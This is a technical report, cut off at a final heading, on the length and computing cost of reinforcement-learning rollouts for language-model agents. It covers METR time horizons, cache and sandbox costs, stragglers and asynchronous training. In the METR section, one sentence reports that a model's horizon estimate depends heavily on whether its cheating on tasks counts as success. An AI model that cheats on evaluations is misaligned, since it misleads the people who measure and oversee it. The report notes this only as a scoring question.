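# The cost of long reinforcement-learning episodes, and the gap between training length and deployment length

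## What a training episode is, and how its length is measured

A language model is a program that produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, other software runs it, the result comes back as text, and the model writes the next command. Companies use agents to repair software, search records and run experiments. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training software adjusts the model to make the behavior behind the good grades more likely. In early work on language models, an attempt was a single reply. An agent's attempt can take hundreds of commands and last for hours, and its length affects both the cost of training and what the model can learn from it.

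### The training loop

Suppose the task is to repair a bug in a code repository, and a set of hidden tests will pass only if the repair works. The training system draws this task from a large collection and starts several attempts at it, all with the same model. One complete attempt, from the prompt to the final score, is a rollout, and the attempts at one task make up a rollout group. Rollouts in a group differ because the model picks each token partly by chance. One may open the right file immediately, while another spends the whole attempt on the wrong function.

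Every rollout needs its own copy of the repository. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that agents edit files and change databases, so if rollouts shared them, a mistake in one would affect the others. Keeping rollouts separate takes a lot of infrastructure. Wolfe quotes one team whose training started 512 isolated environments in parallel at each iteration and crashed the software that managed them.

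The model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the tools, keeps the files and controls what text the model sees. At each step, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, runs whatever command comes back, adds the output to the conversation and checks whether to stop, for example, because the rollout has hit a step limit. Every model has a context window, the most text (counted in tokens) that it can take into account at once. When a long task is about to fill the window, many harnesses use compaction, replacing earlier text with a summary before continuing. The model no longer sees whatever the summary leaves out, but files on disk remain.

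When a rollout ends, the tests run and produce a score, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The policy update then changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) based on a batch of finished rollouts. The most common recipe, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the average of its group. If three of eight rollouts pass, the average is 0.375, so each passing rollout is 0.625 above average and each failing one is 0.375 below. (GRPO usually also divides these differences by the spread of the scores.) The update makes the tokens the model generated in passing rollouts more likely and those in failing rollouts less likely. It normally skips text returned by tools, since the model did not write it. If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

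In this simple form, every generated token in a rollout gets the same credit. Training reinforces a pointless detour in a passing rollout as much as the edit that fixed the bug, and can distinguish the two only by comparing many rollouts. Wolfe notes that developers often add intermediate scores for long tasks to give finer guidance.

A training episode is the stretch of activity that the scorer grades by its outcome, and the update credits that grade to the actions in it. In most agent training, an episode is one rollout. An episode continues through compaction, because the final score still reaches the actions taken before the summary. But compaction can split rollouts of the same task into differing numbers of separate texts. Wolfe quotes the developers of a model called GLM-5.2, who gave up group comparison for this reason and switched to a method that judges each rollout by itself, using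 a component that estimates at each token how well the rollout is going. If a developer splits a long task into parts and scores each part without regard to what comes later, each part is an episode, however long the whole task takes.

### Five measures of length

People describe the length of a rollout in at least five ways, and the results can look very different. The bug repair is an example, and all its figures are illustrative.

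The opening text, which contains the instructions, tool descriptions and bug report, is 10,000 tokens long. The agent makes 40 model calls. In each call the model generates 500 tokens of reasoning and commands, and the tools then return 1,500 tokens of file contents or test output. The model therefore generates 20,000 tokens in all.

The number of tokens processed is far higher, because the input to each call includes the whole conversation so far. The first call has 10,000 tokens of input, the second 12,000, and the fortieth 88,000. The input totals 1.96 million tokens, nearly a hundred times what the model generated, even though the complete transcript would fit in 90,000. If the model takes 10 seconds per call and the tools take 20, the rollout lasts 20 minutes. A competent engineer who had never seen the repository might need two hours for the same task.

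| Measure | The illustrative repair | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 20,000 | How much the model writes before it acts |
| Tokens processed (input) | 1.96 million | Number of calls, size of tool outputs, compaction |
| Model calls | 40 | How much work the model puts into each call |
| Time on the clock | 20 minutes | Speed of the servers, slow tools |
| Time a human would need | 2 hours | The human's skill and knowledge of the code |

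Input tokens also dominate real runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems and found that input tokens drove the cost. In the runs they examined most closely, text that the model had already processed at an earlier call was the largest category in every phase of the work. Providers cache the results of processing such text and charge less for reusing them. According to *FlowPlan* (2026), this lowers the price but not the number of tokens processed. On the security problems in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), one model averaged 88.8 turns and about 11.1 million input tokens per run, or about 125,000 input tokens a turn. These counts include cached text, and *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* warns against comparing input counts between harnesses because they handle context and caching differently.

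The evidence suggests that none of these measures can stand in for the others. For the problems that Bai and colleagues used, experts' estimates of how long a human developer would need correlated only weakly with token use (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). About 11% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. Token use also varied by model, with Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 using, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. Shortening the text can even raise the bill. In one experiment cited in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned raised it by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns recovering what it had lost.

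Garg (2026) gives an extreme example in *Rethinking Environments for Long-Horizon Work*, a talk on training environments. A financial analyst may need days to change the color scheme of a huge workbook by hand, but an agent can do it with a short script. The task is therefore very long when measured in human time, but trivial by any measure of the agent's own effort.

### How METR derives a time horizon

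METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, nonetheless uses hours of human work for its time horizon, the best-known statistic about long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid skilled people to make timed attempts at them. One of the easiest, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, takes about 3 seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster, takes around 8 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, an average that one very slow person can't raise much. Where METR has no usable human times, it uses estimates.

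Agents then attempt each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which starts near certain success on very short tasks and falls toward zero on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The other two numbers, h and β, are chosen for each agent so that the curve fits its record as closely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 16 hours and β is 0.86 (illustrative figures again), the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours, or one fifth of the 50% horizon. That drop is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

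An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The calculation does not include the agent's own running time. A 16-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human 16 hours, and it may finish such a task in far less. METR estimates that agents are several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and write code quickly. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent might also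 run for days solving a thousand separate one-hour problems in a row, but METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the later problems don't depend on the earlier ones.

The human times are rough. A later analysis by METR (2026) suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that estimates are less accurate. METR relies mostly on estimates for the longest tasks. In its enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, 31 of the 228 tasks take 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The times also depend a good deal on who does the work. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. David Rein, a co-author, told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the aim was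 to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, which Rein admitted is hard to pin down.

Scoring can change the result even more than timing. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR considered neither figure robust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also sorts agents' tasks by estimated hours of human work.

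### Training episodes, deployed runs and the length gap

A deployed run is one stretch of work by an agent in real use, from the instruction until the agent stops or someone resets it. The model and harness may be the same as in training, but a deployed run has no scorer at the end and can last as long as its user is willing to pay for it.

The length gap is the length of a deployed run divided by the length of a training episode, both in the same unit, and its size depends on the unit chosen. Suppose training episodes resemble the bug repair, with 40 model calls in 20 minutes, and a user deploys the agent on a large program whose tests take many minutes to run. The agent makes 400 calls in 20 hours and spends most of that time waiting. The length gap is then 10 in model calls and 60 in wall-clock time. Either figure is valid, but dividing a 16-hour time horizon by a 20-minute rollout is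 not, because the horizon measures human working time and the rollout is timed in machine hours.

Some harnesses create borderline cases by letting an agent keep notes from one session to the next. An agent that someone resets every evening may then resume each morning roughly where it left off. By the definition above, each day is a separate run, but an action on Monday can still produce results on Friday, so for some purposes the whole week is the more sensible length to compare with a training episode.

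The length gap matters because an action earns no credit from a training episode if its benefit arrives after the episode is scored. The same action could be well worth taking in a deployed run that lasts for days.

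## How the computing cost of a rollout grows with its length

In a rollout, graphics processors (GPUs) run the model, and ordinary servers run the agent's commands and tests. The GPUs usually account for most of the cost. Their work grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens, and faster if the model has to keep a long conversation in its context.

### Operations per token

To read or write one token, a model uses each of its active parameters about once, in one multiplication and one addition. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and the active parameters are the ones in that part. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion of them for each token, so it needs about 44 billion operations per token.

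Each token also goes through attention, the step that relates it to the text already in context. The 100,000th token has a hundred times as much text before it as the 1,000th, so this step costs about a hundred times as much. Summed over a transcript of L tokens, the cost of attention is proportional to L². The total is roughly

C(L) = 2NL + aL²

where a depends on how many layers the model has and how wide the attention is in each. L counts every token in the transcript once, whether the model wrote it or a tool returned it.

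The second term hardly matters for short rollouts. For a model with 30 billion active parameters and an a of 1 million (illustrative values), the two terms are equal at 60,000 tokens, where the total is about 7 × 10^15 operations. A rollout ten times as long, at 600,000 tokens, takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, or 55 times as many. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which compute rises in proportion to the number of steps. That is reasonable for the paper's rollouts, which averaged between 2,600 and 11,400 tokens, but it would badly underestimate the compute for a rollout of 500,000 tokens.

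If the context is compacted whenever it reaches W tokens, and the summaries are short, the transcript consists of L/W stretches, and attention takes aW² operations in each. The second term of the formula becomes (L/W) × aW², or aLW, so the total is again proportional to L. With W at 60,000, the 600,000-token transcript takes about 7 × 10^16 operations, less than a fifth as many as without compaction. A sliding window that always holds W tokens needs about twice as many attention operations as compaction, because the context never shrinks.

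Savings in practice can be smaller. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) tested a context manager on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long computer-use tasks. The ordinary agent's context grew past 200,000 tokens, while the managed agent's levelled off at about 65,000. The managed agent cost more at first because managing the context took extra model calls, but it became cheaper before turn 200 and had cost 34.1% less by turn 500.

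### Stored context

The formula assumes that the model processes each token only once. This requires the server to keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in every layer so that attention can use them when later tokens arrive. Without the cache, each model call would have to reprocess the conversation from the beginning. In the illustrative bug repair, that would multiply the first term by about 22, because the model would process 1.96 million input tokens instead of the transcript's 90,000.

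Providers charge less for cached input because it takes less computation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, or $0.40 per million if they are already in the cache, and $40 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). At those rates, the bug repair costs about $2.25 if every repeated token comes from the cache, and about $16.50 if none does.

At a quarter of a megabyte per token, a plausible figure for a large model, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 25 gigabytes of memory. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes single requests whose caches grow to tens of gigabytes. Memory therefore limits how many rollouts a server can run at once. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) estimates that limit by dividing the number of tokens the cache can hold by the average length of a rollout. A server with 400 gigabytes available for the cache could run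 160 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, but only 16 of 100,000. A longer rollout also holds its memory for more time, so its memory use in gigabyte-hours grows roughly with the square of its length.

Tools make this worse. While a test suite runs, the rollout's cache either sits unused in expensive memory or is deleted to make room for another rollout, and the server has to recompute it later. A server also has to recompute the cache when the rollout's previous call went to a different server. Xu and colleagues wrote a scheduler that accounts for where each rollout's cache is. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, it raised throughput by up to 1.6 times when the servers were busy.

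Sparse attention also reduces computation, by relating each token to a limited number of earlier ones instead of all of them. The attention term then grows roughly in proportion to L, as it does with compaction, but the 2NL term stays the same. With a sliding window, the server can also free memory by deleting cached data for tokens outside the window. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) builds on earlier work showing that sliding-window models run more stably if they also keep a few anchor tokens, usually the first ones in the text. In other designs, relevant tokens can be selected from anywhere in the conversation, so the server has to keep the full cache, and the selection takes some computation too. FlashAttention, a widely used program, speeds up ordinary attention by moving less data, but the number of operations still grows with the square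 of the length.

### The cost of learning from a rollout

After a rollout ends, the trainer runs the transcript through the model again and works backward through the network to calculate how each weight should change. The usual estimate for this is 6N operations per trained token, which *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) takes from earlier work on scaling. Generation adds 2N, for a total of 8N. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) reaches the same total for GRPO by counting about four forward passes (single runs of the text through the model) per rollout. It counts seven for PPO, an older method that usually trains a second model alongside the first.

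When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on coding tasks, they used 192 GPUs to generate rollouts and 64 to train, and the trainer still spent 30% of its time waiting. The operation count above would suggest the opposite split, with three times as much hardware for training as for generation. One likely reason generation needed more is that a model writes one token at a time, so the GPUs spend much of their time fetching weights and cached context from memory, whereas the trainer can process a whole transcript at once. Chen and colleagues also started more rollouts than they needed and discarded 60% of them, mostly because others finished first. Operation counts are useful for comparing a short rollout with a long one, but they are a poor guide to how many GPUs a developer needs.

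### Sandboxes, tools and grading

A developer also pays for each rollout's isolated environment, called a sandbox. The best figures on production use come from Amazon. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a service that created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs on coding tasks. They estimate that the sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. The model in those runs was small, with about 3 billion active parameters, so the percentage would probably be lower with a larger model.

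Most of the money spent on sandboxes pays for time they spend waiting. In the rollouts that Yan and colleagues traced, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their existence waiting for the model's next command. Sandboxes in a separate sample used, on average, only 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory reserved for them. A sandbox has to stay open between commands to keep the agent's programs running, so its cost depends on how long the rollout takes in real time, even if the sandbox computes very little.

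Yan and colleagues found that keeping spare sandboxes ready cut the typical wait for a grading sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but reserved 2.46 times as much processor time. Three pairs of training runs did not show that this made training faster. Grading itself can take longer than the wait for a sandbox. Running the tests took 8–11% of the time per policy update with one test suite and 38% with two.

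He and colleagues measured how these costs vary between kinds of task, using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The total tool time below is the number of steps multiplied by the time per call.

| Kind of task | Steps | Tokens per rollout | Time per tool call | Total tool time | Grading time | Failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math with code | 3.4 | 2,600 | 0.9 s | 3 s | 0.4 s | 7% |
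| Apps and tools | 9.6 | 5,200 | 1.1 s | 11 s | 0.9 s | 11% |
| Web browsing | 12.7 | 7,900 | 2.4 s | 30 s | 1.8 s | 14% |
| Software repair | 18.2 | 11,400 | 6.3 s | 115 s | 41 s | 19% |

A software rollout had about four times as many tokens as a math rollout but nearly forty times the tool time. GPU utilization was also lower, at 38% on software compared with 61% on math. A failed rollout costs money but provides no training signal, so a failure rate of 19% raises the cost of each usable rollout by nearly a quarter. The longer tasks in this comparison were therefore more expensive per token as well as in total, although they differed in more than length.

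The choice of sandbox technology matters less for long rollouts than for short ones, because a rollout starts its environment only once. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same fixed commands on single containers, a hosted sandbox service, containers managed by Kubernetes, and cloud virtual machines. (A container is a lightweight isolated environment that shares the host's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own.) The time from requesting an environment to running the first command varied by a factor of up to 110, with the hosted service fastest and the virtual machines slowest. On a heavier workload, which included copying a repository and running tests, the gap between those two fell to a factor of about 1.9.

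For rollouts of 150 steps, the slowest sandbox took 42.5 seconds and the fastest 23.4, excluding the model's own time. Over a million rollouts, that is 11,811 worker-hours versus 6,495, a 1.8-fold difference. Graviet and colleagues work at Daytona, a sandbox provider, and have an interest in the difference looking large. If the model takes 10 seconds per call, 150 calls take 25 minutes, and the 19 seconds saved are a little over 1% of that. Small delays on each command deserve more attention because their total grows with the number of steps. An extra tenth of a second per command adds 4,167 worker-hours over a million rollouts.

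A developer who rents sandboxes may pay more than Amazon does for its own. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) says that commercial services can be expensive at the scale of reinforcement learning and runs its agents on the developer's own servers instead. Some tools also charge per use. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes a charge for every search and page visit when it calculates the cost of web research agents. If an agent hands work to other agents, their tokens and tool calls add to the cost too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) concludes that this cost makes methods that need many rollouts per task impractical without further engineering.

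If an AI research task requires the agent to run experiments on GPUs, those experiments could easily become the largest cost. For example, a rollout might train a small model on eight GPUs for an hour. At the rental price He and colleagues use for an Nvidia H100 GPU, $2.50 per hour, the experiment costs $20, and 64 rollouts cost $1,280, not counting the agent's own tokens. The cost rises further if the GPUs also stay reserved while the agent generates tokens.

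### From one rollout to a training run

The cost of the model's share of a whole training run is approximately

B = S × M × L × p

where S is the number of policy updates, M the number of rollouts per update, L the average number of tokens per rollout and p the price per token. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes rollouts ten times longer has to make do with a tenth as many, or find a lower price per token.

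M has to include the rollouts that the developer generates and then discards. L can change during training. In another of Chen and colleagues' runs, the number of tool calls per rollout and the response length both roughly tripled, so a budget based on the first few updates would have been much too low. p depends on L, because tokens cost more in long contexts unless something caps the context length.

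The best-known attempt to put a dollar figure on this comes from Mechanize, a company that builds and sells training tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated what it costs to train on one task. In their experience, rollouts on the hardest tasks already averaged around 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Transcripts had been growing about fivefold a year, so they expected 500,000 within a year. For the price per token they used the $15 per million that xAI charged for output from Grok 4, and they assumed 64 rollouts per task:

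500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

They then assumed that a developer would use each task in five training runs, bringing the computing cost to $2,400 per task. At that price, they argued, it makes little sense to save money by buying poor tasks, and AI companies should soon be willing to pay a few thousand dollars for a good one. This conclusion suits a company that sells tasks, but the arithmetic could still be right.

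One of the inputs appears to be wrong. Erdil and colleagues say DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a group size of 64, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives 16 rollouts per question. The 64 may come from an earlier model, DeepSeekMath, which used groups of that size according to *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025). With 16 rollouts, the cost per task falls to $120, or $600 over five runs. A run can also go through its tasks more than once. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, went through its questions 1.6 times, for about 26 rollouts per question. That would raise the cost per task from $120 to $192.

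Still, 64 is not unreasonable for hard tasks. Chen and colleagues give 8 or 16 as the usual group size but use 64 for writing GPU programs. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and heard that buyers want a task to produce at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. They put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. They also quote the $2,400 estimate, but they take it from Mechanize, so it isn't independent support.

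In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum two weeks later, ryan_greenblatt (2025) guessed that a long rollout on a hard software task costs between $0.10 and $1, and that a developer might run 100 to 1,000 of them, for a total of $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize's figures imply a much higher cost of $7.50 per rollout. Replying to a comment about the Mechanize article, ryan_greenblatt said it overstated spending by "maybe 10x or more". That reply referred to what companies would spend on acquiring the average training environment, which is related to the $480 of computing but separate from it.

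ryan_greenblatt explained the difference in cost per rollout by saying that companies also train on many smaller tasks, don't always use a lot of reasoning tokens, and can easily charge customers three times what the computing costs them. He agreed that the gap would be much smaller for the hardest software tasks alone. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks to count, since Mechanize was pricing a demanding task of the near future and ryan_greenblatt was pricing a typical task of 2025.

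### The same sum at current prices

According to Willison, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both charge $40 per million output tokens. At that price, Mechanize's calculation gives $20 per rollout and $1,280 for 64 rollouts. But the calculation counts the whole transcript as output, and in agent work most of the text usually comes from tools. It also omits the charge for processing the conversation again at every call.

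A more careful estimate uses the pattern of the bug repair, which starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per call, 500 of them written by the model. A transcript of 500,000 tokens then takes 245 calls. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the model's output costs about $5 and new input about $4. The cached input adds up to nearly 62 million tokens, which costs about $25 even at $0.40 per million, bringing the rollout to $34. If the harness cuts the context back to 10,000 tokens each time it reaches 100,000, the cached input costs only $5 and the rollout about $14, not counting the cost of writing the summaries.

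| Calculation for a 500,000-token rollout | One rollout | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's method at $15 per million | $7.50 | $120 | $480 |
| Mechanize's method at $40 per million | $20 | $320 | $1,280 |
| Separate prices, no limit on context | $34 | $540 | $2,150 |
| Separate prices, context capped at 100,000 | $14 | $230 | $900 |

Researchers often exclude cached input from their cost figures, as *Agentic Aggregation* does. This makes little difference for short runs, but in the uncapped example it would leave out nearly three quarters of the total cost.

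These are all list prices, which a developer training its own model doesn't pay. The list price has to cover profit, research and the spare capacity that keeps replies fast at busy times. No customer is waiting for a training rollout, so the developer can pack many onto each GPU and accept that each one runs more slowly. Erdil and colleagues counter that the developer could have sold that GPU capacity to customers at list price. This holds if customers would have bought it. Otherwise, the cost is closer to that of running the hardware. Dividing by ryan_greenblatt's factor of three lowers the cost of the capped rollout from $14 to a little under $5.

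The GPU time used in Chen and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-235B-A22B provides a rough check on the cost. Its 256 GPUs together produced 1.95 usable rollouts per second, each with at most about 32,000 tokens. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, each usable rollout cost about 9 cents, including the policy updates and the discarded rollouts but not the sandboxes. The GPUs were H200s, which are newer than the H100, so the true rental price may be somewhat higher. The cost per million tokens was about $2.80 if every rollout reached the maximum length, and more if they were shorter. At $2.80 per million, half a million tokens would cost about $1.40. The leading companies' models are probably larger and more expensive to run.

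These figures suggest that a 500,000-token rollout costs the developer of a leading model a few dollars. The forum estimate of $0.10 to $1 fits rollouts of tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens but seems low for half a million. Mechanize's estimate of $7.50 uses a retail price and a token count that ignores cached input, but these errors partly cancel, leaving it within a factor of a few of the likely cost.

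### What a longer rollout displaces

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 10,400 policy updates with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens, and later at 65,536. If the average rollout was 10,000 tokens and the price was $3 per million tokens (both illustrative assumptions), the budget equation gives a cost of about $160,000 for the full run. The same number of rollouts would cost about $8 million at 500,000 tokens each, and $80 million at 5 million tokens each. These estimates exclude sandboxes and experiments, and are valid only if compaction keeps the price per token constant.

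A large AI company can afford $80 million, but it may prefer to run fewer rollouts. Results from He and colleagues suggest that it should cut repeated attempts at the same task first. They separately varied the number of training environments, tasks and rollouts per task, and measured how quickly a model's failures declined. According to their fitted curves, ten times as many environments removed about 61% of the avoidable loss (a measure based on the success rate), ten times as many tasks removed 45%, and ten times as many rollouts per task removed only 22%. Their models were small and their rollouts short, so the same proportions may not hold for tasks that take hours.

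There is also a limit to how small a developer can make each group of rollouts. *Comparative Analysis* tested groups of 2, 4 and 8 on a small model and found training least stable with 2, since the group average then depends heavily on chance. Difficult tasks also need larger groups because a group with no successes provides no learning signal. If a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has only a 28% chance of containing a success, compared with 73% for a group of 64. Long tasks are often hard, so the tasks whose rollouts take the most compute may also need the most rollouts.

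## Why long rollouts slow training down, and what asynchronous training recovers

A developer who needs more tokens can buy more GPUs, but extra GPUs can't make a single rollout finish much sooner, because its tokens and commands have to come one after another. In synchronous training, every policy update waits for all of its rollouts. If the longest rollout in each batch takes T hours, then S updates take at least

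S × T

hours, however many GPUs the developer has. For 1,000 updates, that is 7 days with 10-minute rollouts, 167 days with 4-hour rollouts and 2.7 years with 24-hour rollouts. The 10,400 updates of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take nearly five years at 4 hours each.

Extra GPUs bring diminishing returns even when rollouts last only minutes. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software. Rollouts took 81.8% of the run time, even with four times as many GPUs as the policy updates. Going from 16 to 24 rollout GPUs shortened the rollout phase by only 10.3%. The researchers estimate that with unlimited GPUs, rollouts would still take 216 seconds per update, compared with 164 seconds for the training computation. The estimate is based on the average rollout length, so waiting for the slowest rollout would take longer.

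This is because each reading of the model's weights from memory can serve many rollouts at once. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) found that the output of a single H100 running a 7-billion-parameter model rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts, up to 128. If a developer spreads the same rollouts over more GPUs, each GPU does nearly as much reading but generates fewer tokens.

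Longer rollouts slow generation far more than they slow policy updates. *Libra* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured both phases with Qwen3-32B-Base on competition math problems. When the output grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the rollout phase took 95 times as long (from 30 seconds to 2,850), while the training phase took only 3.9 times as long (from 135 seconds to 527).

### Stragglers

A straggler is a rollout that runs much longer than the others in its batch and holds up the update. In another of the *Libra* measurements, with Qwen3-14B on software tasks from a collection called R2E-Gym, the longest 10% of rollouts accounted for over half of the total rollout time. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, profiled Qwen3 coding agents on programming contest problems and found that both token counts and tool times were highly skewed. In their measurements of completion times,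 the slowest rollout took over four times as long as the median. They write the duration of a batch as

batch time = max (queueing + tokens × time per token × slowdown + tool time)

where the maximum is over all rollouts in the batch, and the slowdown is the factor by which other rollouts on the same GPUs delay this one. If the median rollout takes an hour and the slowest takes four, half of the rollouts are finished in the first quarter of the phase, and much of the hardware then has little to do.

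Slow rollouts are hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that rollouts from the same prompt often differ greatly in length, because one attempt passes its tests immediately and another needs several corrections. Failed tool calls are a useful warning sign. In two R2E-Gym tasks where tool calls failed, the agent made 46 and 50 calls and reached the limit of about 41,000 tokens, whereas it finished two tasks without failures after 8 and 9 calls.

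Both systems therefore revise their predictions while a rollout is running. Heddle uses a small language model to estimate the remaining length after each step, and Libra looks up how long earlier rollouts with the same pattern of tool results ran. They then give better hardware to the rollouts likely to finish last. This works because several GPUs can share the computation for one token, which is wasteful for short texts but speeds up long ones. In Libra's tests, eight GPUs generated 430 tokens per second for texts of 16,000–32,000 tokens when each worked separately, and 1,220 when all worked together. Heddle raised rollout throughput by up to 2.5 times, and Libra raised the throughput of the whole training process by up to 4.2 times. Neither method helps much if a rollout is slow because the agent is waiting for a two-hour test suite.

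Sandboxes can cause stragglers too. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed training of Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench with 32 GPUs. Update cycles without failures averaged 366 seconds, and the model spent 54% of that time generating. Cycles in which an environment failed averaged 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the rollout time. Gao and colleagues encountered such failures in about one in ten production cycles, which would add only about 4% to the length of a run with these timings. The increase would probably be larger for long rollouts, since each one has more opportunities to fail.

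### Training while rollouts are still running

Asynchronous training makes updates while other rollouts continue. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a large model, and *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a piece of training software, explain versions of the same cycle. It usually has separate GPUs for rollouts and training, and works roughly as follows:

1. The rollout GPUs keep a large pool of rollouts in progress. When some finish, new ones start immediately in their place.
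2. The scorer grades each finished rollout, and the system puts it in a buffer. It also stores which version of the model wrote each token, and the probability that version gave to the token.
3. When the buffer contains enough rollouts, the trainer takes a batch and makes a policy update.
4. The trainer sends the new weights to the rollout GPUs. They pause briefly, load the weights and continue the unfinished rollouts.

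A simpler version lets the rollout GPUs generate one batch while the trainer works on the previous one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, notes that this still leaves hardware idle, because the rollout GPUs wait at the end of each batch for the longest rollouts to finish.

Step 4 matters a lot for rollouts that last hours. If the trainer makes seven updates during a rollout, eight versions of the model may write parts of it. The pause itself is short. *When Shards Fly* (2026) reduced it from about 7 seconds to about 1 second for a 30-billion-parameter model. The key-value cache, which the old version computed, can add more overhead. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a widely used system called AReaL discards the cache and recomputes it with the new weights. For a transcript of 500,000 tokens,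 that means reprocessing everything so far at each update. If the system keeps the old cache instead, the new version continues from intermediate results that don't quite match its weights.

Several developers update the model's weights without waiting for rollouts to finish, then continue the unfinished rollouts under the new weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this made training up to four times faster on the same hardware with no loss of accuracy. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that can stop a rollout after any token, save its state and resume it later under new weights. Saving the state also preserves unfinished rollouts when another job needs the GPUs, which matters more when each rollout represents hours of work.

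The speedup depends on the baseline. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with 128 GPUs and reached the same scores about twice as fast as with conventional training. Their baseline generated enough rollouts for 32 updates at once, the most that remained stable. Gao and colleagues found that RollArt's update cycles were 2.05 times faster than those of a synchronous system and 1.35 times faster than those of a system that overlaps by one batch, which implies that overlapping by one batch gives a speedup of about 1.5 over the synchronous system. They also ran RollArt for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model for Qoder, a coding product.

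Putting idle training GPUs to work can also speed up training. PEARL uses them for rollouts between updates, and Alibaba's elastic scheduler, covered in a later section, moves hardware to where a run needs it.

### The limit that remains

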